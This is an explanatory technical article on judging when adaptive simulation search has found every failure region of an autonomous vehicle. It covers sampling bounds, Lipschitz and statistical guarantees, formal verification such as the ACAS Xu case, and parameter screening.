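# Knowing when adaptive failure search has found all failure regions

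## Failure regions, boundaries and adaptive search

Adaptive failure search tests autonomous vehicles in simulation. The vehicle's control software runs through a series of simulated missions, and a search program uses the results so far to choose the next ones. Most of the computing time then goes to conditions in which the vehicle is likely to fail or change its behaviour. The method produces a list of failures, but even a long list does not show whether the vehicle also fails in conditions that the search never tried.

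Testers use simulation because trials with the real vehicle are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate that more than 11 billion miles of road driving would be needed to show, with 95% confidence, that an automated car is 20% safer than a human driver. Military testers face the same problem and have fewer vehicles to test. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists "Automated Outlier Search and Boundary Testing" among its methods for planning tests. It also warns that the performance of black-box software, whose workings the tester cannot inspect, is unknown in scenarios that nobody has run.

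### Scenarios and the pass/fail rule

A simulated test starts from a list of numbers. *Delivering Test and Evaluation Tools for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles to the Fleet* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple mission in which an uncrewed underwater vehicle crosses a 2-kilometre area to a waypoint and must reach a recovery point before its battery runs out. The area contains three square obstacles, each 400 metres on a side. The parameters are the east and north coordinates of the obstacles' centres, six numbers in all, and a scenario is one choice of all six. The scenario space is the set of all scenarios the tester can make by varying the chosen parameters within their ranges. Zhong and colleagues call a set of ranges ("between 10 and 20 metres per second") a logical scenario and a set of exact values ("15 metres per second") a concrete scenario.

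After each run, a rule turns the simulator's measurements into a verdict. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) uses a score tree for this. Thresholds convert the continuous measurements at the bottom of the tree, such as the closest distance to an obstacle, into passes and failures on single objectives. Logical rules then combine these into two yes-or-no verdicts at the top: mission success (the vehicle completed its tasks) and safety success (it hit nothing, stayed out of forbidden areas and came home). A run therefore has four possible outcomes.

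A failure region is a connected part of the scenario space in which the system fails, and a pocket is a small failure region separated from the others. The performance boundary is the part of the space where a small change in the scenario switches the outcome. In the 2019 article, Mullins and colleagues give an example in which the vehicle collides when an obstacle is at coordinate 0.80. When the obstacle is at 0.79, the vehicle gets past it, estimates that the remaining route is too long for its fuel, and turns back to the recovery point.

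The scoring rule determines whether that switch separates failure from success. If only collisions count as failures, the vehicle fails at 0.80 and passes at 0.79. If it must also reach the waypoint, it fails in both scenarios, which can then belong to a single failure region. Failure regions therefore depend on both the vehicle and the scoring rule, so changing a threshold alters them.

Random effects make the boundaries of failure regions less sharp. When Mullins and colleagues added ocean currents and navigation drift to their simulation, three runs of the same scenario ended in three different outcomes: full success, safety success only, and mission success only. In their plots, the boundaries were clear lines without drift but widened as drift increased, until the whole scenario space counted as boundary. When outcomes vary like this, a failing scenario is one in which the vehicle fails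 with more than some stated probability.

### The shapes that failure regions take

Adaptive search can work only if one result gives information about nearby scenarios. The best evidence that it does comes from ordinary software testing, where researchers have mapped which inputs make a faulty program fail. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) describes three patterns in these inputs, following a classification by Chan and others.

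- In the block pattern the failing inputs fill one or a few compact areas. A program might apply a wrong formula whenever two inputs X and Y both lie between 0 and 10, so that the failures fill a square.
- In the strip pattern they form a long, narrow band. This happens when a program compares an input with the wrong threshold. If it switches formulas at Y = 0 where it should switch at Y = 1, it goes wrong only between those two values, but it does so for every value of X.
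- In the point pattern they lie in isolated spots across the whole space. A program that subtracts where it should add, but only when X and Y are both multiples of 4, fails in this way.

Chan and others held that block and strip failure patterns are more common than point patterns, and several independent studies agree that failing inputs tend to cluster. Bishop found that the large majority of the faults he examined produced connected failure regions with sharp edges. Ammann and Knight found the same kind of continuity in hypothetical missile-control programs, but their scan could have missed a pocket narrower than the spacing between test inputs. All this work concerns programs with numeric inputs. A vehicle simulation also takes numeric inputs, but it is a much larger program, so each tester has to check the assumption that these findings apply to it.

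Clustering helps a search map a region it has already hit, but it doesn't show how many other regions exist. In *Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2020) developed a method that starts from one failing input and works outwards to the edges of its region. They assumed that the program had a single failure region to keep the problem manageable, but noted that faulty programs commonly have more than one.

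### The adaptive loop

Engineers at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT), an adaptive search for underwater vehicles. The Defense Department's Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the department's test ranges, sponsored the work, and naval test facilities have used the tool to plan trials in the water. *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems* (Mullins, 2018) describes the procedure.

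1. The engineer chooses the parameters and their ranges, the scoring rule, the total number of runs and the size of a batch. The program rescales every parameter to the range 0 to 1, so that it can measure distances between scenarios that mix metres, minutes and degrees.
2. The program draws a first batch of scenarios at random, and the simulator runs them.
3. The program fits a surrogate model to all the results so far. This is a cheap statistical model that predicts the outcome of scenarios not yet run.
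4. The program draws a fresh set of candidate scenarios at random, more than one batch can hold, and uses the surrogate model to give each candidate a score.
5. The candidates with the highest scores form the next batch. The simulator runs them, and the program returns to step 3 until it has spent all its runs.

In the largest study in his dissertation, Mullins varied 18 parameters, including the start time, the positions of five obstacles and the order of the survey areas. The search submitted a million runs in batches of 10,000. About 117,000 of these runs yielded no valid mission, for instance because an obstacle lay on top of the recovery point.

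Everything that makes the search adaptive happens in step 4. The score that worked best in RAPT's own trials uses the nearest neighbours of a candidate X, meaning the handful of completed runs closest to it in the scenario space:

score(X) = σ(X)^g × d(X)^v

Here σ(X) is the variance of the outcomes among those neighbours, and d(X) is their mean distance from X. The engineer chooses the exponents g and v.

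The variance factor is large where neighbouring runs ended differently, as happens near a performance boundary. It directs runs to places where the search has already found something, which is called exploitation. The distance factor is large where few runs have taken place, so it directs runs to unexplored areas, which is called exploration. With g at 0, only distance counts, and the runs spread out evenly. With v at 0, only variance counts, and the search can keep sampling a stretch of boundary that it has already covered densely.

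For outcomes that are simply pass or fail, Mullins replaces the variance with the share of neighbour pairs whose outcomes differ. Suppose two candidates have ten neighbours each. If five of the first candidate's neighbours failed, 25 of the 45 pairs differ, a share of 0.56. If one of the second's failed, 9 pairs differ, a share of 0.20. Suppose also that the first candidate's mean distance from its neighbours is 0.05 and the second's is 0.20. With both exponents at 1, the scores are 0.028 and 0.040, so the program selects the second, more remote candidate. Raising g, the exponent on the share, to 2 changes the scores to 0.015 and 0.008, so the program selects the first, which is on the known boundary. If all ten neighbours agree, the score is zero at any distance. This is one way that lock-in can arise, where a search keeps sampling one known boundary and no longer reaches others.

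An earlier version of RAPT, which Mullins and colleagues described in 2017, used a Gaussian process as its surrogate model, which gives both a predicted value and an uncertainty at every point of the space. The score multiplied the slope of the prediction by the uncertainty. Like the nearest-neighbour score, it therefore favoured points that showed signs of a boundary and were far from past runs. But the computation needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, and Mullins found it infeasible for large data sets with many parameters. The nearest-neighbour score needs little more than a table of past runs.

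RAPT searches for boundaries between outcomes, while other searches steer directly towards failure, for example by preferring scenarios in which the vehicle nearly collided. This difference matters little for completeness. If the parameters vary continuously, any failure region that does not fill the whole scenario space has a boundary, so a search that found every boundary would also have found every failure region.

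### Three meanings of "all failures found"

A tester who says a search has found all failures may mean every failing scenario, every failure region or every underlying cause. These are different claims, as a small invented example shows.

A vehicle passes through a channel with one obstacle in it. The obstacle's position between the left and right banks and the strength of the current each vary from 0 to 1. The software has two faults. An error in the clearance calculation makes the vehicle fail whenever the obstacle is within 0.1 of either bank. An error in the steering correction makes it fail when the current is above 0.8 and the obstacle is within 0.2 of the left bank. The two sets of failing scenarios overlap near the left bank and form one connected region, while the clearance error alone produces a second region near the right bank.

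Suppose that the search has found one failure near each bank, both in a weak current. It has then hit every failure region, but both failures come from the clearance error. After the developers correct that error, the vehicle still fails on the left in a strong current. Suppose instead that the search has found two failures on the left, one in a weak current with the obstacle at 0.05 and one in a strong current with the obstacle at 0.15. It has then found both causes but missed the region along the right bank. In neither case does the tester know every failing scenario. Each region contains infinitely many, so knowing them all would mean knowing exactly where the region's edges are.

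Real systems show the same mismatch. Mullins and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a system with only two kinds of outcome can have an unlimited number of boundaries if its behaviour is periodic, so that a single cause recurs across the space. Conversely, they acknowledged in a 2019 article that a tester who sees only external behaviour may be unable to tell whether two outcomes come from different behaviours inside the software.

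A single failing simulation run is enough to show that a failure region exists. Tracing the region's edges takes many more runs, and identifying its cause requires access to the software or its logs. Even without the edges or causes, a search that has hit every region gives developers at least one example of the vehicle failing in each.

### The running example

In this invented example, an underwater vehicle has to complete a mission in a scenario with eight parameters, x1 to x8. The failure regions are known exactly, which is never the case in practice. Each parameter is scaled to the range 0 to 1 and varies independently and uniformly, so the volume of a region equals the probability that a random scenario falls into it.

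| Parameter | Stands for | Matters in |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | strength of the current | region A and pocket B |
| x2 | density of obstacles | region A |
| x5 | bearing of a second vessel | pocket B |
| x6 | time at which GPS is lost | pocket B |
| x7 | battery level | pocket B |
| x3, x4, x8 | conditions with no effect on the outcome | neither |

Region A contains every scenario in which x1 and x2 both exceed 0.8. It covers 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the scenario space. Pocket B contains every scenario in which x1 lies between 0.3 and 0.4 and x5, x6 and x7 each lie in a particular band of width 0.1. It covers 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, of the scenarios. The vehicle fails in every scenario in A or B and passes in all others.

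Region A is 400 times as large as pocket B and much easier to see. On a plot of x1 against x2, A fills one corner, and every run in that corner fails. No plot of two parameters shows B as clearly. On a plot of x1 against x5, B lies within a small square, but only 1 in 100 runs there fails, because failure also requires x6 and x7 to be within their bands.

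## Stating how complete the search must be and what that costs in runs

Passing runs alone cannot show that no failure region remains. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) defines testing as checking a system's behaviour for selected parameter values and inputs, and verification as proving that all its possible behaviours meet the requirement. A black-box tester cannot inspect the software, so they have to assume something about it to make any claim about scenarios that nobody ran. The assumption determines how strong the claim can be and how many runs it takes.

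### Why a finite number of runs is not enough

Suppose a vehicle passes every one of n runs. The parameters vary continuously, so there are gaps between the tested scenarios however large n is. A second vehicle could behave exactly like the first, except that it fails inside a tiny ball in one of those gaps. Both vehicles would produce the same n results, so the tester cannot tell from the results which one is in the simulator.

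Adaptive search has the same limitation. The earlier results that guide it are the same for both vehicles, so it runs the same scenarios on both. A randomized search might hit the ball by chance, but for any fixed number of runs, a small enough ball makes the probability of a hit arbitrarily low.

A computer can represent only finitely many scenarios, but there are still too many to run them all. If the simulator kept just three decimal places for each of eight parameters, there would be about 10^24 scenarios. At a thousand runs per second, trying them all would take about 30 trillion years.

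In practice, testers accept less than proof. Sitorus and colleagues describe a convention under which a system counts as safe if a finite search finds no failure, or if the estimated probability of failure stays below an acceptable threshold. To claim more, the tester has to rule out the second vehicle. One way is to assume that pockets below a certain size do not matter, that the safety margin cannot drop so quickly, or that the vehicle's response follows a statistical model. The other is to inspect the software and check that it contains no such exception.

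### A smallest region worth finding

The simplest course is to fix a volume v and ignore any failure region smaller than that. If the search draws scenarios uniformly over the whole space, each run misses a region of volume v with probability 1 − v. Independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − v)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

P(hit) = 1 − (1 − v)^n

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − v), which is close to 3/v for small v. Region A in the running example has a volume of 0.04, so 74 runs are enough. Pocket B has a volume of 0.0001 and takes 29,956 runs. The chance of having hit B is below 10% after 1,000 runs and 63% after 10,000. Raising the required chance to 99% increases the number of runs for B to about 46,000.

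If the vehicle fails only some of the time inside a region, the probability that a run produces a failure there is v times the region's failure rate. A region the size of B where half the runs fail would therefore take about 60,000 runs.

The formula applies only to runs drawn uniformly and independently. If an adaptive search places 27,000 of its 30,000 runs along the edge of region A, at most 3,000 are uniform, and the chance that at least one of those hits B is at most 26%. The other 27,000 may also hit B, but the formula can't be used to calculate how likely that is.

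The search needs more runs when there may be several regions and it has to hit them all. With ten pockets the size of B, 30,000 runs have a 95% chance of hitting any particular one, but only about a 60% chance of hitting all ten. For k regions of volume v or more, adding up the chances of missing each one shows that the chance of missing at least one after n runs is at most k(1 − v)^n. Keeping that below 5% takes about ln(20k)/v runs, which is 53,000 for the ten pockets.

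The tester does not know k, the number of regions, but can put an upper limit on it. Separate regions cannot overlap, so at most 1/v of them can have a volume of v or more. For v = 0.0001 the limit is 10,000 regions, and the calculation gives about 122,000 runs. That is only four times as many as it takes to find a single region, and it is enough to hit every region of at least that size, however many there are. Working out which hits belong to the same region takes further runs.

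The 95% is the chance that the runs hit a pocket of the stated size if one exists. This differs from the probability that the vehicle has no such pocket, which also depends on how common these pockets were to begin with. Suppose that half of all comparable vehicles have one pocket the size of B and the rest have no faults. If a vehicle passes all 30,000 runs, the probability that it has the pocket falls from 50% to about 5%. If nine in ten vehicles have the pocket, the same result lowers the probability from 90% to 31%.

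### Small regions in many dimensions

A failure region with a small volume can still be wide when there are many parameters. A cube that covers a fraction s of the range of each of d parameters takes up s^d of the space. With two parameters, a square that takes up 1/10,000 of the space covers 1% of each parameter's range. With eight parameters, a cube with the same volume covers 32% of each range. A vehicle could then fail whenever all eight parameters fall within those intervals, and a random run would still hit the region only about once in 10,000 runs.

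| Parameters that matter | Side of a cube holding 1/10,000 of the space | Volume of a cube with side 0.1 | Uniform runs for a 95% chance of hitting the cube with side 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 299 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 29,956 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 10^−8 | 300 million |
| 18 | 0.60 | 10^−18 | 3 × 10^18 |

The row for 18 parameters corresponds to the largest study in Mullins's dissertation, whose search submitted a million runs. The same number of uniformly sampled runs would have a 95% chance of hitting a region that fills 3 millionths of the parameter space. With 18 parameters, a cube of that volume covers almost half the range of each parameter.

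Pocket B is 0.1 wide in four parameters and extends over the full range of the other four, so it belongs in the row for four. If the failure also required x2, x3, x4 and x8 to lie in bands 0.1 wide, the pocket would be 10,000 times smaller and would take 300 million runs. The hitting probability depends on how many conditions must hold together for the vehicle to fail, not on how many parameters the scenario has.

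A tester should therefore state the smallest region the search must find as a volume, then work out what shapes a region of that volume can have. With eight parameters, a promise to find any failure that persists over a tenth of each parameter's range requires 300 million runs. A promise to find any region holding 1/10,000 of the space requires 30,000 runs for a single region, but the search could then miss a cube spanning nearly a third of each parameter's range.

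### A limit on how fast the safety margin changes

A pass/fail verdict discards information that the simulator has already computed. Suppose the scoring rule requires the vehicle to stay at least 100 metres from every obstacle. The safety margin is the closest distance during the run minus 100 metres. Runs with margins of 50 metres and 1 metre both pass, but the first is further from failure.

To turn this into a guarantee, the tester needs a limit on how quickly the margin can change from one scenario to the next. Mathematicians call such a limit a Lipschitz constant, L. If the margin is m(x) in scenario x and m(y) in scenario y, then

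|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L × (distance between x and y)

Suppose the margin changes by at most L = 500 metres per unit of distance in the scaled scenario space. If a run passes with a margin of 50 metres, every scenario closer to it than 50/500 = 0.1 must also pass. In general, a run that passes with margin m rules out failures in a ball of radius m/L around it. If these balls together cover the whole space, it is certain that no failure region of any size remains, whereas the hitting formula gives only a probability.

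The search needs many runs because balls, too, have tiny volumes in many dimensions. In eight dimensions, a ball of radius r has volume π⁴r⁸/24. A ball of radius 0.1 fills about 4 parts in 100 million of the search space, so the search needs at least 25 million runs even if every run passes with 50 metres to spare. The actual number is higher because balls cannot fill a space without overlapping. A plain grid needs 15 values of each parameter to leave no gaps, which takes 2.6 billion runs.

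The number of runs also depends on how the tester measures distance. If distance means the largest difference in any single parameter, one run clears a cube with sides of 0.2, so five values per parameter cover the space in 390,625 runs. But the same L is then a much stronger assumption, because it means that shifting all eight parameters by 0.1 at once can change the margin by at most 50 metres, instead of 141 metres under ordinary distance.

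Any vehicle that fails somewhere also has scenarios in which its margin is close to zero. The balls around these scenarios shrink to zero radius as the margin approaches zero, so no finite number of runs can settle every scenario near a boundary. The tester has to accept a tolerance ε, for instance by leaving unsettled every scenario whose margin is within 10 metres of zero.

In *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020) studied how many runs a search needs when it can choose each point using all earlier results. The search must return a set that contains every point where the function equals a given level and no point where the function differs from that level by more than ε. If the function is the margin and the level is zero, this set contains the entire performance boundary. They proved that for Lipschitz functions of d parameters, the number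 of runs grows in proportion to 1/ε^d in the worst case, and that no deterministic algorithm can do better. A uniform grid achieves the same rate, so with eight parameters, halving ε multiplies the number of runs by 256 for both a grid and the best adaptive search.

The proof uses a pair of functions much like the two vehicles above. One function is zero everywhere, and the other is zero except for a bump of height 2ε on a small ball. A limit on the slope gives the bump a minimum width, so only a limited number of such balls fit side by side in the space. The bump could be in any of them, so the search has to look in each.

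Stronger assumptions reduce the number of runs needed. If the slope of the function also changes at a limited rate, the number of runs grows only as 1/ε^(d/2), so halving the tolerance with eight parameters takes 16 times as many runs. If the function also has a simple bowl shape, the exponent falls to (d − 1)/2 and the factor to about 11. According to Bachoc and colleagues, this gain typically extends to functions made up of finitely many such bowls. A space with a few rounded pockets might fit that description, but a tester who does not yet know the pockets can hardly be sure that it does.

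Adaptive choice can still save runs in ordinary cases. Bachoc and colleagues' algorithm divides the space into cubes, measures the function at each cube's centre, and discards cubes where the value is too far from the level for the function to cross it within the cube. It then subdivides only the remaining cubes. If the vehicle passes with a large margin across most of the space, the algorithm discards most cubes early. The saving disappears if the margin is small nearly everywhere.

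All of this assumes that L is known. Physical limits can sometimes supply it, since a vehicle with a given top speed can travel only so far in a given time. However, the margin also depends on decisions in the software, and if those decisions make the margin jump, no finite L exists. Estimating L from the steepest slope between completed runs gives only a lower bound, because the margin may change more steeply somewhere between those runs.

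Underestimating L can cause a large error in the number of runs. If the true L is 500 metres and the tester estimates 250 from the runs, the tester will use a radius of 0.2 for each run instead of 0.1. In eight dimensions the ball is then 256 times as large, and the minimum number of runs seems to drop from 25 million to about 96,000. Bachoc and colleagues assume that the smoothness is known and leave algorithms that adapt to unknown smoothness to future work. A guarantee based on an estimated L therefore holds only if the runs have already sampled the steepest part of the response.

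### A statistical model of the response

A Lipschitz constant has to hold for the steepest slope anywhere in the space, so a search that relies on one needs many runs. A statistical model instead describes how the margin usually varies and attaches a probability to the scenarios between runs. *Part-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) uses such a model to work out what a tester may conclude when the runs are used up and no failure has appeared, a question that failure searches generally leave open.

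Part-X divides the scenario space into boxes and tries to classify each box as passing or failing. It uses a continuous margin, which is positive if the system meets the requirement and negative if it does not.

1. In each box without a classification, the program runs a minimum number of scenarios spread across the box. It fits a separate Gaussian process to each box and then adds runs where this model suggests the margin may be lowest.
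2. The program computes a range of plausible margins at many points in the box, namely the prediction plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. If even the lowest plausible margin is above zero, it classifies the box as passing. If even the highest is below zero, it classifies the box as failing.
3. The program cuts every undecided box into equal pieces along a randomly chosen parameter and returns to step 1.
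4. Classified boxes also receive some further runs, most of them in boxes where the model still leaves a substantial probability of failure. If the new results contradict a classification, the program reopens the box.

The process ends when the runs are used up, when every box has a classification, or when the undecided boxes reach a minimum size. The tester then has a map of the failing boxes and an estimate of the share of the space where the system fails. Using one model per box makes it possible to fit a margin that varies smoothly in one part of the space and sharply in another, and it helps with separate failure regions. Pedrielli and colleagues tried the method on standard mathematical test functions and on a benchmark based on the F-16 aircraft. The procedure can also evaluate runs from another search tool, classifying the boxes without adding more runs.

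The main theorem bounds the volume of failing scenarios inside boxes that the program has classified as passing, and gives a minimum probability that the bound holds, provided that an event called C_k occurred in every iteration. C_k is the event that the wrongly classified volume is at most a tolerance ε times the share of the space that the program has classified. The theorem therefore assumes something very close to what the tester wants to establish. Pedrielli and colleagues add a lemma with a lower bound on the probability of C_k, but they build it from the same factors as the conditional bounds.

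The theorem also requires the margin to be bounded and to be smooth within subregions of the space. The first runs must produce a model that passes cross-validation, a check in which the model predicts runs left out of the fitting. The analysis also assumes that the Gaussian process's hyperparameters, which set how strongly and how quickly the margin varies, are known in advance. In practice, the algorithm estimates at least the overall variance from the runs, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the program a tester would use.

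Even if all the conditions hold, the guaranteed probability can be low. For a single box with n runs it is at least 1 − δ, where

δ = (ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n

Here p is the model's probability of failure in that box, and α is a significance level chosen by the tester. For several boxes, the program multiplies the values of 1 − δ. Suppose 100 boxes are classified as passing, with p at 0.01 and α at 0.05. With 1,000 runs in each box, or 100,000 in all, δ is 0.022 and the product is a guarantee of about 10%. With 10,000 runs in each box, or a million in all, the guarantee rises to 76%. Part-X reduces α each time it cuts a box, which lowers these figures further. Halving each of eight parameters once produces 256 boxes, more than the 100 in this example.

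The guarantee also limits only the volume missed and does not limit the number of regions missed. If the tester tolerates an error of 0.1% of the space, the search could miss ten pockets the size of B and still meet the guarantee. If a box contains B but no run falls in B, the box will look safe unless the margin visibly declines towards the pocket. Classifying that box as passing relies on the model's smoothness assumption, so the assumption deserves more scrutiny than the resulting percentage.

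### Access to the inside of the system

A tester with access to the software and the equations of the vehicle's motion can sometimes prove that no failure exists, covering whole sets of scenarios at once. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) attempts such a proof for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. The original design used a very large table of rules, which engineers compressed by a factor of 1,000 into 45 small neural networks. The networks choose once a second whether the aircraft should make a weak or strong turn to either side or not turn.

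Earlier work had mostly checked single decisions, such as whether the networks command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead. Bak and Tran checked the closed loop, in which each command changes the aircraft's position and so affects the next command. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks, which left a finite number of cases. They then worked backwards from collisions, dividing all possible collision states into small sets and calculating which states could have led to each set one second earlier. They repeated this until no earlier state remained or until they reached a state in which the aircraft were still outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet. Reaching such a state meant they had found a path from a normal start to a collision.

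The first, coarse grid gave about 1.27 million sets of collision states. The program usually found a collision in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. The original networks, without rounding, also produced collisions from the same starting states. In one case the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system commanded a turn that brought it back.

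Bak and Tran then narrowed the conditions and proved that the rounded version never collides when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof required checking 3.7 million cases, which took about 32 minutes. The original system did collide at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

They also measured how well random simulation does on the same problem. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulations for aircraft at the same altitude, drawing the starting conditions uniformly from the full operating range. Each batch found 17 collisions on average. Another 100 batches, for aircraft whose vertical separation was shrinking, found an average of 0.07 collisions each, so at least 93 of them found none. At that rate, the hitting formula gives about 64 million runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collision.

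The simulations found collisions in only a limited part of the space. With the aircraft at the same altitude, the fastest aircraft to collide in 150 million simulations was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward analysis found a collision at 882. With shrinking vertical separation, the figures were 343 and 964. A tester with only the simulation results could easily have concluded that the problem was confined to slow aircraft.

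The proof assumes that the intruder flies straight at a constant speed, that the sensors are perfect, and that the aircraft follows every command exactly and at once. It checks for collisions only at one-second intervals. It applies to the version with rounded inputs, and Bak and Tran point out that it does not show the original version to be safe. An operator who wants the guarantee would have to fly the rounded version. The method is practical because a few numbers describe an encounter between two aircraft. A finer grid quickly increases the number of cases, as would more vehicles or obstacles.

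Proof has been harder to obtain for larger systems. In 2021, Zhong and colleagues reported that formal verification in automated driving was limited to single components or simple scenarios, and that nobody had proposed a method for verifying a complete driving system. Perception software was a particular obstacle because it usually consists of several deep neural networks.

Proving properties of conventional code has recently become easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes joint work with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years, which made them impractical for most projects. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof. A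 separate program, the Rocq Prover, can check such proofs mechanically, so nobody has to read them all.

Fuzz testing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026) describes a project that turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, after which Claude proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a crash. Along the way, it found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the widely used library libexpat. Like the ACAS Xu result, this shows that failures can remain after extensive testing and be found when someone attempts a proof.

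These proofs are narrow in scope, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, they cover 239 test entry points and assume a modelled RISC-V processor and Linux environment. They prove that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An underwater vehicle's software could meet these conditions and still steer into an obstacle. To prove that it does not, someone has to write down what the vehicle must do and how the vehicle and the water behave. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty is now choosing the right specification, model and assumptions, because a checked proof holds only for those.

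### What each assumption costs

Runs can show that a Lipschitz constant or a statistical model is wrong, but they cannot confirm that either holds across the whole space. The size of the smallest failure region the search must find is instead a decision about which failures matter, and the tester has to justify it by the effect a missed region of that size would have in service.

| Assumption | What the tester can claim | Cost | How to check the assumption |
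|---|---|---|---|
| None | The vehicle passed or failed in the scenarios that the simulator ran | The runs already made | Nothing to check |
| Regions smaller than 1/10,000 of the space do not matter | The runs had at least a 95% chance of hitting one particular region of that size, or every such region | About 30,000 uniform runs for one region, about 122,000 for all | Work out how often missions would enter a region of that size and how serious the failure would be; confirm that the program drew the runs uniformly |
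| The margin changes by at most L per unit of distance | No failure exists inside the balls around passing runs | At least 25 million runs with eight parameters and a radius of 0.1 | Derive L from physical limits and the code; look for pairs of nearby runs whose margins differ by more than L allows |
| The margin follows a statistical model, as in Part-X | The failing volume inside boxes classified as passing is probably below a bound | Depends on the number of boxes; a million runs for 76% with 100 boxes in the calculation above | Compare the model's predictions with runs left out of the fitting, especially in boxes classified as passing |
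| The tester knows the software and has a correct model of its surroundings | No failure exists within the model and the specification | 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes for the ACAS Xu speed range that Bak and Tran proved safe, plus the work of modelling | Compare the model with trials of the real vehicle; have engineers review the specification; let a proof checker verify the proof |

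## Deciding which scenario parameters can be left out

A realistic mission has many more adjustable conditions than a search can easily handle. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), a rear-end collision with only four parameters gives more than 60,000 concrete scenarios. Testers therefore look for parameters that do not affect the outcome and fix them at a standard value. However, the search cannot find a failure that depends on a value it never tries. *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* (2023) reports from a case study that having too many open variables makes it hard to draw conclusions, while fixing too many may cause the tester to miss critical scenarios.

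Dropping a parameter that has no effect doesn't make uniform sampling more efficient, because the failure regions still fill the same fraction of the parameter space. In a grid with ten values per parameter, though, dropping three of eight such parameters cuts the number of runs from 100 million to 100,000. Adaptive searches also benefit, because most of them rely on distances between scenarios.

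### What irrelevant parameters do to an adaptive search

RAPT's nearest-neighbour score becomes less useful if half the parameters have no effect. Two scenarios that differ only in those parameters can be far apart, so a candidate's neighbours give little information about it.

Mullins used sensitivity scaling. The program fits a classification tree, which predicts the outcome through a series of splits on single parameters, and calculates how much each parameter contributes to the prediction. It then multiplies each parameter by that contribution before measuring distances between scenarios, so differences in an unimportant parameter barely affect the distance.

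Mullins tested the scaling on an artificial problem with three inputs and known boundaries, to which he added between 0 and 10 inputs that had no effect. Each search had 10,000 runs. Without scaling, precision (the share of runs close to a boundary) fell by about 90% as the number of added inputs grew. The search was then about as good as a space-filling design, which spreads its runs evenly and ignores the results. With scaling, precision fell by only about 15%. Mullins suggested that removing the inputs that had no effect might work even better.

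This is a good argument for screening out parameters that have no effect. The added inputs had no effect anywhere, so ignoring them could not hide a boundary. But the experiment did not include a parameter that decides the outcome only in a small region, and such a parameter can look almost exactly like an irrelevant one.

### Morris elementary effects

The Morris method is the cheaper of the two usual screens. Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, describe a common version. The program picks n baseline scenarios at random. From each baseline it changes one parameter at a time by some amount Δ, keeps the others where they were, and calculates the elementary effect:

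elementary effect = (outcome after the change − outcome at the baseline) / Δ

The mean absolute effect of a parameter over all baselines measures its overall influence. Taking absolute values stops increases and decreases from cancelling out. A large standard deviation means the effect varies between baselines, either because the response is nonlinear or because the effect depends on other parameters.

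Morris screening with n baselines and M parameters takes n(M + 1) runs. Sarrazin and colleagues cite a study in which 25 baselines were enough for screening, or 225 runs for eight parameters. The size of an elementary effect depends on the units of the output, so there is no general cut-off for removing a parameter. Analysts often use Morris to shorten a long list of parameters and then apply a more precise method to the rest, as *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025) does. If Morris wrongly removes a parameter, the second method can't correct the error because it tests only the parameters that remain.

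### Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of the output Y among the parameters. The first-order index measures what a parameter does on its own:

S_i = Var(E[Y | x_i]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | x_i] is the average output when x_i has a given value and everything else varies. The total-effect index also includes every interaction with other parameters:

T_i = E[Var(Y | x_~i)] / Var(Y)

The symbol x_~i stands for all parameters except x_i. T_i is the variance of the output when x_i varies and the other parameters are fixed, averaged over all settings of those parameters and divided by the total variance.

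An input can have a first-order index (S) of 0 and a total-effect index (T) of 1. Lo Piano, Lachi and colleagues (2026), in *An Adjusted Ersatz Discrepancy for Global Sensitivity Analysis*, give the example Y = (x1 + x2) mod 1, the fractional part of the sum of two uniform inputs. Y has the same distribution whatever the value of x1, so a scatterplot of Y against x1 shows no pattern and S1 is 0. T1 is 1 because x1 determines Y completely once x2 is known. For this reason Sarrazin and colleagues consider only the total effect suitable for screening.

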